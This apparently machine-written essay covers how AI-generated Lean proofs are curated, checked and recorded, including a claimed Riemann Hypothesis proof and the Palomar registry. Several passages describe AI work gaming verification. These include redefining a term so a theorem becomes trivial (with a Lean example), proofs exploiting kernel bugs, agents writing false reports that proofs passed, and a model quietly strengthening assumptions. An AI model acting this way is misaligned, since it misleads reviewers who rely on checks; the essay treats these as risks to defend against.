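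Coordination matters as much as skill. Ruben Van de Velde argued in the same thread that Mathlib's advantage comes from having a single formal version of a concept such as a group or the real numbers. Two projects that use the same version can combine their theorems immediately. If their versions differ slightly, someone first has to prove that they agree, and they may not. Putting all the code in one repository solves this problem only if somebody makes the projects share their definitions.

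Joseph Myers suspected that duplication can also compound. Suppose AI code is ten times too long at every level of a theory, because agents prove many special cases of each result and the next level builds on all of them. A theory with n levels would then be 10ⁿ times too long. Agents that search for existing results or remove duplicates should do better, but this risk explains why producing proofs faster does not necessarily give mathematicians a larger usable library.

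### The case for machine-maintained interfaces

The best argument against careful curation is that it leaves much of mathematics out of reach of AI systems. They can attempt Erdős problems because people can state them with Mathlib's definitions, but they cannot attempt most questions in areas Mathlib does not cover. Buzzard guessed that about 1,000 more definitions, perhaps fewer, would be enough to state the big new theorems in every area. He thought people would need at least several years to supply them, while a less careful library might have them in months. He was testing the idea of such a library rather than proposing it, and he accepted that people should still check the important definitions.

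The mathematician Alex Kontorovich questioned whether interface design needs people in the long run. He listed a formaliser's steps, from searching the library and drafting a definition to testing it with small lemmas and revising it, and could not see one that AI would never do well. Other agents could then shorten, generalise and reorganise the code.

He also relayed AI researcher Christian Szegedy's argument that mathematics is self-correcting. Mathematicians revise a definition when the theorems they expect from it fail, and agents could do the same. Tau Ceti's organisers call AI-written definitions untrustworthy at first, but expect trust to grow as contributors prove more theorems about them and connect them to other subjects.

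This argument is convincing only if later work in a library uses the earlier definitions. An agent that finds a definition awkward may write its own instead, and then nobody learns that the first one was wrong. Shreyas Srinivas warned in Buzzard's thread about the collection of subtly different definitions that could result. The risk is lower in Tau Ceti, where reviewers check for reuse, than in an archive of independent projects.

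Bryan Wang made a more modest case for a shared machine-maintained library. Wang argued that people will produce AI-written Lean code whether or not Mathlib accepts it. Without a shared library, much of that code will end up in separate repositories that diverge from Mathlib and from each other. On this view, it is fair to compare the library with those repositories, since most of the code would never have met Mathlib's standards.

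### Evidence on design and reuse

There is stronger evidence that agents can maintain code than that they can design interfaces. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports case studies in which agents formalised numerical software. The largest gain in correctness came when experts specified how the code should represent the problem, what it could assume and how its versions had to correspond. Agents worked well once people had set this structure but were unreliable at designing it. These case studies come from scientific software, but choosing representations and assumptions is much the same task in pure mathematics.

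Srinivas had a similar experience in an informal trial, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to formalise a well-known theorem on the impossibility of consensus between computers. The first definitions went smoothly, but the model then added very strong assumptions to internal lemmas. When he objected, it moved those assumptions up the proof or changed the definitions. He spent less than three hours on the trial, and newer models may do better, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

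Rémy Degenne asked in the thread whether AI systems would still prove theorems well if they had to rely on other AI systems' sloppy definitions instead of Mathlib's. In the Hamilton project, agents built a very long argument on definitions outside Mathlib. This does not settle his question, because the authors reviewed the interfaces, and they credit Jack McCarthy with early work on tensors that became central to the project.

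Ilin cites an unpublished audit of research-level formalisations, which found that they reused Lean Pool more than any other outside repository. Some projects in Lean Pool also build on others, such as a proof in additive combinatorics that uses an existing library on entropy. This is encouraging for shared maintenance, but it is weaker evidence that interfaces designed by AI get reused, because in September 2026 people had written 70 of Lean Pool's 211 projects themselves and had contributed to another 39. The audit's result would be more informative if it separated reuse of definitions written by people from reuse of those written by AI agents.

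Adding reusable interfaces need not make a project much slower to compile. When contributors added them to Lean Pool's copy of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes and Euler proofs, compile time rose from about 880 seconds to 888. This comparison doesn't account for the work of choosing the interfaces or show whether anyone has used them.

Growth figures are even weaker evidence of quality. By late November, Lean Pool's *lean-pool* README listed 406 projects and 14.9 million lines, up from 3.2 million lines in September. An archive grows whenever someone adds a project, even if no other project ever imports it. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) proposes more useful measures for agent-written code, namely how much it uses Mathlib and how much its own files use each other. Even these measures only count connections, so they don't show whether a definition is good.

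Ilin's account of how language models judge quality is also incomplete. Models reviewed submissions for problems such as unfaithful statements and duplicate definitions, but nobody independently checked whether the reviews were accurate. The median report cost $0.20 among 285 early ones and the equivalent of about $89 among six from a newer version of the service, which the project later paused. Ilin also says a person wrote only one page of the paper and AI produced almost all the rest. The counts of failed projects are easier to trust than the paper's interpretation of them, because others can rebuild the old versions.

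A contributor to a February 2026 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) suggested using the separate libraries as a trial for AI-written code. The contributor argued that such code often looks polished, so it should prove useful in other projects before anyone considers it for Mathlib. Tau Ceti's policy allows this because, although its organisers will not submit its code to Mathlib, Mathlib contributors may take definitions from it and revise them. Anyone who does so must understand the code and vouch for it under Mathlib's rules.

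## Certifying a proof that nobody has read

Mathlib requires contributors to understand the code they submit and to vouch for it. Nobody could have submitted Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on those terms. Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, made the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code and found no comments. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

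They relied on checks that formalisers also use on smaller projects, in this order: a successful build, the axiom report, a comparison with a challenge file, and a recheck of the proof with independently written kernels. Each later check can catch errors that the earlier ones miss.

### Builds and axiom reports

A successful build rules out ordinary mistakes in the proofs, but not a `sorry` or an added axiom. This holds only if nothing interfered with Lean while it ran.

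*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its blue check marks beside a very short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The proof exploits a bug in a function that cuts pieces out of strings, not a fault in the kernel. All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the bug. The Hamilton release uses 4.29.0 and Alpöge's library uses 4.33.1, so a clean build of either is weak evidence by itself that the proof is correct, although there is no sign that either proof exploits the bug.

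Chow and colleagues requested axiom reports for five main theorems to find any `sorry` or added axiom, and each report listed only the three standard axioms. These let one replace a statement with an equivalent one, choose an element of a nonempty collection, and treat related objects as equal, just as 3 and 10 count as the same number in arithmetic modulo 7. Chow and colleagues warn against calling such a proof "axiom-free". They also warn against calling it "constructive", since the choice axiom gives no method for finding the element.

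Lean's list of the axioms a proof depends on can change even if nobody edits the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers for which Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms and Lean 4.36.0 lists three. The newer version finds a different library proof of a routine fact, which uses `Classical.choice`. A claim about axioms should therefore name the version of Lean that produced the list.

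Chow and colleagues also distinguish an audit of one theorem from two wider audits:

| Audit | What it inspects | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| One theorem | The exact statement and every axiom its proof depends on | Whether other declarations are sound |
| Everything imported | All declarations available while the theorem compiles, whether or not its proof uses them | Which of them the theorem depends on |
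| The whole repository | Every source file, for placeholders, added axioms, unsafe shortcuts and copied or generated code | Exactly what a given theorem depends on, or whether it is the right theorem |

Someone who only wants to cite Hamilton's theorem needs just the audit of that theorem, but anyone building on the rest of the library needs the wider audits too.

The Hamilton project's acceptance conditions draw on more than one of these audits. Under the current protocol, a headline theorem counts as finished only if no placeholder remains in the results it depends on or in the source files within the task's scope. A fresh build must also produce no warnings, the axiom report must list exactly the three standard axioms, and the working copy must contain no unrecorded changes, so that other people can download and test the same version. The orchestrator also inspects edits to the source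 for changes outside a worker's task. The conditions do not require a comparison with a challenge file or a check by a second kernel.

### Comparing the proof with a challenge file

An axiom report gives a theorem's name and leaves the reader to find out what the theorem states. In a large library, an agent could change the meaning of a familiar term in a file that nobody thinks to open. Comparator guards against this. People write a challenge file containing the claimed theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the tool compares it with the finished code, which is known as the solution:

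```lean
-- Challenge file, for people to read
def IsDouble (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℕ, n = k + k
theorem target : ∀ n : ℕ, IsDouble (n * (n + 1)) := sorry

-- Solution, in a separate project
def IsDouble (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℕ, n = k
theorem target : ∀ n : ℕ, IsDouble (n * (n + 1)) :=
  fun n => ⟨n * (n + 1), rfl⟩
```

The two versions of `target` are stated identically, and the solution builds with a clean axiom report. But in the solution every number satisfies `IsDouble`, so the theorem is trivial. Comparator rejects the solution because the tool also compares the definitions behind the statement. It then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and runs the proof through a kernel again.

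If the faulty definition had been in the challenge file, Comparator would have accepted the solution. Somebody still has to read that file, but it can be a few lines long even when the solution has millions. Comparator also checks only correctness. The LeanEval leaderboard accepts any solution that passes Comparator, and according to Lean's description, the benchmark is not meant to measure whether code is readable or reusable.

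### Why one kernel may not be enough

Comparator can be no more reliable than the kernels it runs. The kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found in July 2026 did not affect it, but Lean's developers fixed another bug six days later. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2, a malicious program could exploit this second bug even against someone using Comparator.

The second bug was discovered through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture predicts that if you start with any number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes how Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted disproof, which contained no `sorry`. The kernel had failed to check some of the arguments in a complicated kind of data type. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary code,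 does check them, but a program can bypass it by sending a definition directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers published a fix an hour after his report.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. That version of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The disproof combined the two bugs by using an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and the old nanoda accepted. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still help, because a false proof has to pass all of them, but only if users keep every kernel up to date.

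Lawrence Paulson, a leading developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, is less impressed by independent checking. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), he compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. He says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. He would rather keep complicated features out of the kernel.

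De Moura's account, published two days later, weakens the historical part of this objection. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to find several more faults in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These faults came from a deliberate search, so they do not show how often a second kernel will catch a false theorem in normal use, but they do show that the kernels have different flaws. Paulson's advice about simpler kernels is also compatible with using more than one.

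By October, Lean's developers had added kernels with mathematical guarantees. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. Claude also wrote a proof that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked Claude's proof, so the guarantee still depends partly on that kernel.

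The proof covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler and runtime system that turn it into a working program. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler fault would have to affect both languages in the same way to produce the same wrong result in both programs.

### Buzzard's four questions

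Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard had explained in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how to judge a claim that software has checked an AI-generated proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises his four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
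4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard recommends Comparator for the third question and its "paranoid" mode for the fourth. A reader has to answer the first question without such a tool.

Readers can easily overlook whether a paper's Lean code states its main theorem. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw the paper and the code side by side could easily assume that it did.

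Even compiling the code can require unusual hardware. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A reviewer in this position depends on the people under review, at least for access to hardware.

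### Who checked the Riemann Hypothesis proof

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, answers Buzzard's questions one by one. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed it. Many of the results come from Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who ran a long series of tests and published the logs (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

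| Question | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right statement? | Experts had vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis | The communities certify it as correct |
| Does it compile? | Sutherland, Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University and dozens of others built the library | All 175,187 modules compile |
| Does it prove that statement? | Volunteers compared it with a challenge file, using Comparator and con-leche's own comparison mode | Both tools found an exact match |
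| Does it exploit a bug? | Volunteers ran the official kernel and several others | No kernel rejected the proof |

Sutherland's log and Maier's account together cover all three audits in the Hamilton paper. The axiom reports for the five headline theorems list only the three standard axioms. The library's imports contain 15 axioms in total, all from Lean's core. A text search of the repository found no `sorry`, no added axioms and no code that bypasses the kernel. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a tampered copy.

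The external kernels worked from an export, a data file that contains the complete proof but cannot run code, so malicious code in the original project could not interfere with them. Using an export also deals with the kind of bug that Ilunga exploited. The people who built the library separately reproduced the same export, as did a build in a sandbox with no access to the network or the rest of the machine.

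Maier notes that some of the code bypasses Lean's front-end checks and leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. The false Collatz disproof had bypassed the same checks, so agreement between kernels matters more here than in an ordinary project. The kernels are independent to different degrees:

| Kernel | Who wrote it | What limits its independence | Result for Alpöge's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers, in C++ | It is the standard that the others imitate | Accepted every compiled module |
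| nanoda | Chris Bailey, in Rust | It implements the same logic | Accepted the full export in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro, in Lean | It follows the official kernel closely and had the same bug in July | Accepted every module, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Breitner, in Lean | The official kernel checked its consistency proof | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes |
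| con-ron | Breitner, using AI to translate con-leche into Rust | It uses con-leche's algorithm | Accepted the full export |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 could not process the export because they did not support one kind of data type in the proof. They therefore neither accepted nor rejected the proof. Sutherland then used a newer version of con-leche.

The published accounts disagree on whether the official kernel had checked the exported proof by 21 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities list it among the programs that had. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a news report on Sutherland's log as he updated it the next day, describes the kernel's run on the full export as unfinished, along with the complete Comparator run. Maier reports the same. Someone else's run may have finished earlier, or the communities may have meant the official kernel's check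 of the compiled modules, which Sutherland had completed on the first day.

The gap is small, because other kernels had accepted the full export and two tools had already confirmed the statement. Another result narrows it further. Volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalisation to prove Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Maier reports that the result passed a complete Comparator run, which had to check the proof of the hypothesis too because the proof of the inequality depends on it. Even so, readers could have assessed "full confidence" more easily if the statement had listed each run with its finishing time, as Sutherland does.

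### A statement written before the proof

The zeta function is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n when the real part of s exceeds 1, and mathematicians extend it to the other complex numbers except s = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are known as the trivial zeros. The Riemann Hypothesis states that every other zero has real part 1/2. Mathlib's version, which Sutherland reproduces, takes only two lines. An equivalent form, with the conditions in a different order, is:

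```lean
∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → riemannZeta s = 0 → (∀ k : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The three conditions are that s is not 1, that s is a zero of the zeta function, and that s is not a trivial zero. Lean assigns the zeta function a value at 1 by convention, and the first condition keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported this work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before Alpöge's release, and *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* published the paper in July 2025. Neither they nor Mathlib's reviewers could have adapted the statement to suit a proof that did not yet exist. As part of the same project, Loeffler and Stoll also used the surrounding definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and badly wrong definitions would probably have caused trouble in that proof. When Alpöge's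 code appeared, its checkers only had to confirm that it proved a statement already in Mathlib.

Deriving Robin's inequality further tests the definition. The inequality is that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Readers can understand it without knowing how Lean defines the zeta function. If `riemannZeta` had been the wrong function, the formal derivation would very probably have failed.

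Other famous theorems and conjectures lack this advantage. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in the AI-written library Tau Ceti. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the list.

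He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This makes sense for some errors, since if a definition left out one of the sporadic groups, the classification would be false and a valid proof would be impossible. But if a definition admitted too many groups to the list, the theorem would become weaker and easier to prove, and running more kernels would not reveal the error.

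#### Does the certificate cover the generalised hypothesis?

Alpöge also claims the generalised Riemann Hypothesis, in the version that extends the same prediction to Dirichlet L-functions. These replace each term 1/nˢ of the zeta function with χ(n)/nˢ, where χ is a periodic function called a Dirichlet character. Mathematicians often use the same name for a broader prediction about many more L-functions, such as those of elliptic curves, which the release does not settle.

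The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis, but Sutherland's checks cover all five statements in his challenge file, including the one for all Dirichlet L-functions. Con-leche's comparison mode confirmed all five on the day of the release, and according to *Гипотеза Римана*, a second tool had done so by 22 November. The software evidence for the Dirichlet version is therefore about as good as for the classical one, but the communities vouch for Mathlib's classical statement and do not describe any review of the other four. The challenge file imports only Mathlib, so an expert should be able to review those four without reading any of Alpöge's library.

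### Answering for what nobody can explain

A mathematician who signs a conventional paper can normally defend any step that a reader questions, but nobody can do that for this proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Maier says that nobody, including Alpöge, can explain it from beginning to end. This raises the question of whether people who vouch for such a proof do more than repeat a program's output.

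Chow and colleagues answer a similar question about their own release with what they call layered assurance. Software checks the proofs and their assumptions, other people can repeat those checks on a fixed version of the source, and human reviewers concentrate on the statement, the definitions and the origin of any copied code. People who have done this work can answer for the theorem without having read its proof, because they know exactly what they are claiming, what their evidence is and what would prove them wrong.

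Sutherland published the export, commands for repeating the checks, and a digital fingerprint that identifies the exact file. A doubter with suitable hardware can rerun the checks instead of trusting him. The complete Comparator run takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, and con-leche takes about 50. De Moura warns that the present method will not scale to much larger projects, and one repository already exceeds 50 million lines.

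Reading a proof can also leave its correctness in doubt. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, of the generalised hypothesis. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had contacted Vakil with problems they had found using AI models. Whether or not those problems are fatal, months of expert reading had given the draft less assurance than Alpöge's proof gained in a day.

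#### How the assurance could fail

Someone could still find a fault that the checkers share. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises the worry that one computer is checking another's work. It replies that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another. This is broadly right, but lean4lean reproduced a bug from the official kernel, and the Collatz disproof exploited different bugs in two kernels at once. Passing five kernels is therefore weaker evidence than passing five fully independent tests.

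Claude's involvement is a further reason for caution. It helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Anthropic's Claude Code. This would be a serious problem if the verdicts were Claude's own judgment, but they come from programs that anyone can rerun without an AI model, and Bailey's nanoda reached the same result. I/O errors or misreported logs would also be unlikely to go undetected when dozens of people have built the same library and reproduced the same export.

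Correcting an error could be harder than finding it. If researchers discover another kernel bug, the communities can run a repaired kernel on the stored export and withdraw the certificate if the repaired kernel rejects the proof. They could not easily repair the proof, because nobody understands the argument well enough to say whether a broken step is essential. It is also unclear who would have to act, since the joint statement names two communities but no individual signatories. A named contact for corrections would make the promise behind the certificate more definite.

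#### Truth without an explanation

A certificate is enough for some uses of a theorem. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and a mathematician who accepts the certificate can drop that assumption from any of them without knowing why the hypothesis is true. But someone who wants to extend the method to the L-functions of elliptic curves needs to know how the proof works and where it uses special properties of Dirichlet L-functions, and the checks don't help with that.

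Terence Tao describes the difference by how far people have "digested" a proof. Torres reports that Tao compared three AI-assisted results announced on the same day. A claimed proof about the Euler equations was readable, one about the Navier–Stokes equations was readable but incomplete, and the proof of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis existed only in Lean. On this scale, the result with the strongest formal evidence is the least digested.

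Alpöge drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. He expects others to simplify the argument greatly and plans a proper account. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft explanation of the methods by 22 November.

Chow and colleagues expect AI systems to write such accounts directly from checked code, but they regard the prose as explanation, not as a source of formal validity. Readers will have to check it separately. Bastounis and colleagues showed with the Navier–Stokes proof that a written argument can differ from the accompanying Lean proof. The same could happen with any future paper on Alpöge's proof, and anyone who signs one will have to answer for the explanation as well as the theorem.

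## Recording who did what

Checked code does not show whether a person or an agent chose the statement, or whether anyone compared it with its source. People have to record these facts separately.

Readers also meet more and more code from people they know nothing about. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of new public GitHub repositories mentioning Lean 4 or Mathlib rose from about 60 a month in early 2024 to almost 3,000 a month in September 2026. The paper attributes part of the 2026 rise to coding agents.

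### What a record needs to contain

An outsider who wants to inspect the division of work needs to know:

- the exact version of the source code, because a claim about one version may be false of the next;
- the formal statement and the definitions behind it;
- the mathematical sources, so that a reader can compare the statement with them;
- the human authors, who answer for the claims;
- the tasks that the authors gave to AI;
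- who reviewed the statement for faithfulness, and what they read.

A record can be much more detailed. *LeanFlow* (2026), which describes a workflow for translating papers into Lean, proposes recording, for each declaration d in the code, a set π(d) of the passages, equations or references in the source that justify it. If π(d) is empty, a reviewer knows that nothing in the source supports the declaration and can ask who added it. In the LeanMarathon runs, where agents chose most of the lemmas, such a record would have shown which lemmas came from the papers.

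The system in *EULER* (2026) keeps a record of each Lean check. Each record lists the claim and the version of its statement, the versions of Lean and Mathlib, the compilation result and the axioms used. Other fields describe how well the Lean statement matches the natural-language claim, including its quantifiers and degenerate cases, and what remains to be proved before a larger claim follows. A separate stage recompiles the proof, and the stage that generated the proof has no permission to change that result. Without this rule, an agent could write both a proof and a false report that the proof had passed.

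Even a short record can prevent a misunderstanding. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) points out that, according to its README, OpenAI's public mathematics repository contains results at different stages of verification. Only about 42% of the main results have Lean formalisations. A reader who knew only that the repository contained Lean code might have assumed that Lean had checked all of them.

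### A submission to Palomar

Palomar is a public registry of mathematics verified in Lean. According to the Lean FRO's timeline, Kim Morrison launched it in August 2026. The Lean FRO incubates it with the research institute ICARM. Terence Tao, a member of its scientific advisory board, explained the reasons for it in *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new. He thinks it is hard for readers who aren't Lean experts to check whether a repository proves what its authors claim.

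The code stays in its authors' repository, and Palomar registers one fixed version of it. Lean projects track changes with Git, which gives each saved version, or commit, a 40-character identifier computed from its files and history. Changing even one character of the code produces a different identifier. Palomar asks for all 40 characters. The Hamilton paper prints only the first nine, 8bd406e35, which are enough to find the right version today. But nine characters allow only 16⁹, or about 69 billion, combinations, so someone with enough computing time could construct a different commit whose identifier starts with the same nine.

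#### The challenge and the solution

Palomar offers submitters a template that puts the claim and the proof in different files. `Challenge.lean` states the theorems, and `Solution.lean` connects them to their completed proofs, which can fill many other files. Palomar then runs Comparator on the two files and rechecks the proof with the kernels nanoda and con-ron.

The challenge file may contain at most 1,000 lines and 100 KiB, roughly 100,000 characters of plain text. The definitions it imports, directly or through other files, may come only from Lean's core, Mathlib, Tau Ceti and CSLib, a Lean library for computer science. Each definition needs a precise meaning and a comment explaining it. Code that only the proof uses can come from anywhere, as long as the submitter fixes its version.

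These limits keep the challenge file short, but they don't cap how much a careful reader has to check. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on thousands of lines in Tau Ceti, and a challenge file could import them all in a line or two. Palomar therefore prominently flags any challenge that uses Tau Ceti or CSLib. The flag is useful because Tau Ceti, unlike Mathlib, accepts definitions that no person has judged.

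Palomar's technical rules also exclude some well-known projects in their current form. A submission needs Lean 4.35.0-rc2 or later, and none of its Lean files may exceed 10,000 lines. The Hamilton release and Alpöge's library both use older versions of Lean, so their code would need updating before registration.

#### The metadata

A file called `formalization.yaml` describes the result and records its provenance, authorship, automation, fidelity and review. Several entries, including the method of automation and the review status, start with deliberately invalid values so that the submitter cannot leave in a plausible default by accident. The submitter has to replace these values, and a script lists any that remain.

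For each mathematical source, the submitter chooses one of five relationships: `formalizes`, `adapts`, `independently-proves`, `background` or `other`. A new proof of a published result counts as `independently-proves`. A result that first appears in the formalisation itself has the source type `original-proof`. Stating the relationship would have helped in the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code, where critics and the company could understand "formalisations of the results" differently. If the code had been labelled `independently-proves`, readers would have known not to treat it as a check on the written argument.

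A wrapper, a small repository that presents a theorem proved elsewhere, must identify the underlying project and its exact commit. Submitters can correct the metadata later without changing the registered code, so an author who remembers using an undisclosed tool can add it to the record while readers continue to cite the same version of the proof.

#### Who may submit

Palomar asks people to submit only if they are a responsible author or maintainer of the main formalisation, or have approval from one. Someone who submits a wrapper must say whether they meet this condition for the underlying project, because building the wrapper gives them no authority over the proof. The form records the submitter's relationship to the project, and supporting evidence is optional.

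The rule discourages strangers from registering work that its authors consider unfinished, and it links each entry to someone who has accepted responsibility for the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement on the Riemann Hypothesis named no such person. A submitter who has only obtained approval may still be unable to answer questions about the mathematics, so readers need the authors' names as well as the submitter's.

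According to the template, a successful build or Comparator run does not show that the result is important, new, or faithful to its source, or that anyone has peer-reviewed it.

### A language model as a reader of statements

Comparator cannot compare Lean code with ordinary language, so Palomar uses a language model to compare the formal claim with the informal description registered beside it (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). Experts still have to assess the novelty, significance and mathematical argument.

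The submitter supplies both texts that the model compares, so they can agree with each other and both differ from the source. Suppose an agent formalises the easier version of Erdős problem 124 and then describes that version accurately. The comparison finds no mismatch between the statement and the description, so someone who knows the sources has to notice that Erdős also asked a harder question.

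Used this way, the model can still support human responsibility. If it finds a mistake that human reviewers missed, as models did in the Annals project, the authors still decide whether the criticism is right and can correct the mistake before registration. The model can also read submissions that no expert has volunteered to review.

Authors may stop checking because a model will do it, and readers may mistake a model's pass for an expert's approval. A pass is useful evidence, but human reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* found that it can be wrong. Palomar's rules reduce these risks by requiring a responsible author's involvement and a separate entry for review, but they cannot make the author read the statement.

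Sometimes the record shows that no person has yet reviewed the work. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, on the website noze, reports that the review field for one set of results contained `agent-reviewed`, and concludes that peer review had not begun. The article contrasts this with an OpenAI model's solution of Erdős's planar unit distance problem in May 2026. OpenAI sent that proof privately to independent mathematicians, and nine of them signed a 19-page companion paper. An outsider could ask any of the nine what they had checked, while the label `agent-reviewed`, though accurate, doesn't identify anyone to ask.

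### A short invented record

Suppose two people, Ana Rivas and Carl Lund, formalise the theorem that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Their challenge file contains one theorem:

```lean
theorem infinite_primes_three_mod_four :
    {p : ℕ | p.Prime ∧ p % 4 = 3}.Infinite := sorry
```

They might record the work as follows. The layout is simplified, so Palomar's own script would not accept it as it stands.

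```yaml
# Entered on the submission form
commit: 7c1e09b4d2f86a35e0917bd4c6f2a8135e9d047b
submitter: Ana Rivas, responsible author

# Stored in the repository
description: Infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.
sources:
  - title: Lecture notes on elementary number theory
    authors: [Ben Ode]
    relationship: independently-proves
authors: [Ana Rivas, Carl Lund]
automation:
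  people: Rivas wrote the statement. Lund chose the route.
  agent: Wrote every proof and drafted the description.
fidelity: Same claim as Theorem 4 in the notes.
review:
  status: reviewed by one person
  reviewer: Dana Petit, who wrote none of the code
  scope: Challenge.lean, compared with Theorem 4
```

The commit identifier has to go on the form because it depends on every file in the repository. If Rivas typed it into one of those files, the identifier would change.

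The record tells an outsider to ask Rivas about the statement and Lund about the route. It also shows that Petit did not review the proofs. But software can confirm only part of it:

| Entry | What software can check | What depends on someone's word |
|---|---|---|
| Source version | That the commit exists and contains the files that passed | That the authors consider this version ready to cite |
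| Statement | That the solution proves it from permitted axioms | That it expresses the intended theorem |
| Sources | That each has a title and a permitted relationship | That the relationship is true and no source is missing |
| Authors and submitter | That the fields are filled in | Who did the work, and whether the submitter had approval |
| Tasks given to AI | That the field is filled in | That the account is accurate and complete |
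| Faithfulness review | That the field is filled in | That the reviewer read what the record says |

The entries that matter most for dividing responsibility are the hardest to check with software. Every software check would give the same result if the agent had chosen the route and Lund had only approved it.

Logs can supply some of the missing evidence. *An Auditable Harness for AI-Assisted Lean Formalization* describes a pilot in which software logged 24 attempts by two language models to prove six lemmas about differential privacy, a way of protecting personal data in statistics. The software compared the theorem statement and its surrounding definitions before and after each attempt. All 24 attempts left them unchanged, and 21 compiled. The log also kept the three failures, which a finished repository would normally omit. The pilot is too small to show how often agents tamper with statements,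 but it shows that software can record this part of the work without relying on anyone's memory.

### Lighter ways to disclose AI use

Most contributions are too small for a registry. In January 2026 Terence Tao asked contributors to the PrimeNumberTheorem+ project how they should disclose AI use in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer examines before merging. The discussion, *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs* (Tao, 2026), began with the concern that people who later train AI systems may want to know which code came from AI and which from people. Tao expected that contributors would often forget to add a voluntary sentence disclosing AI use, so he looked for a way to prompt them.

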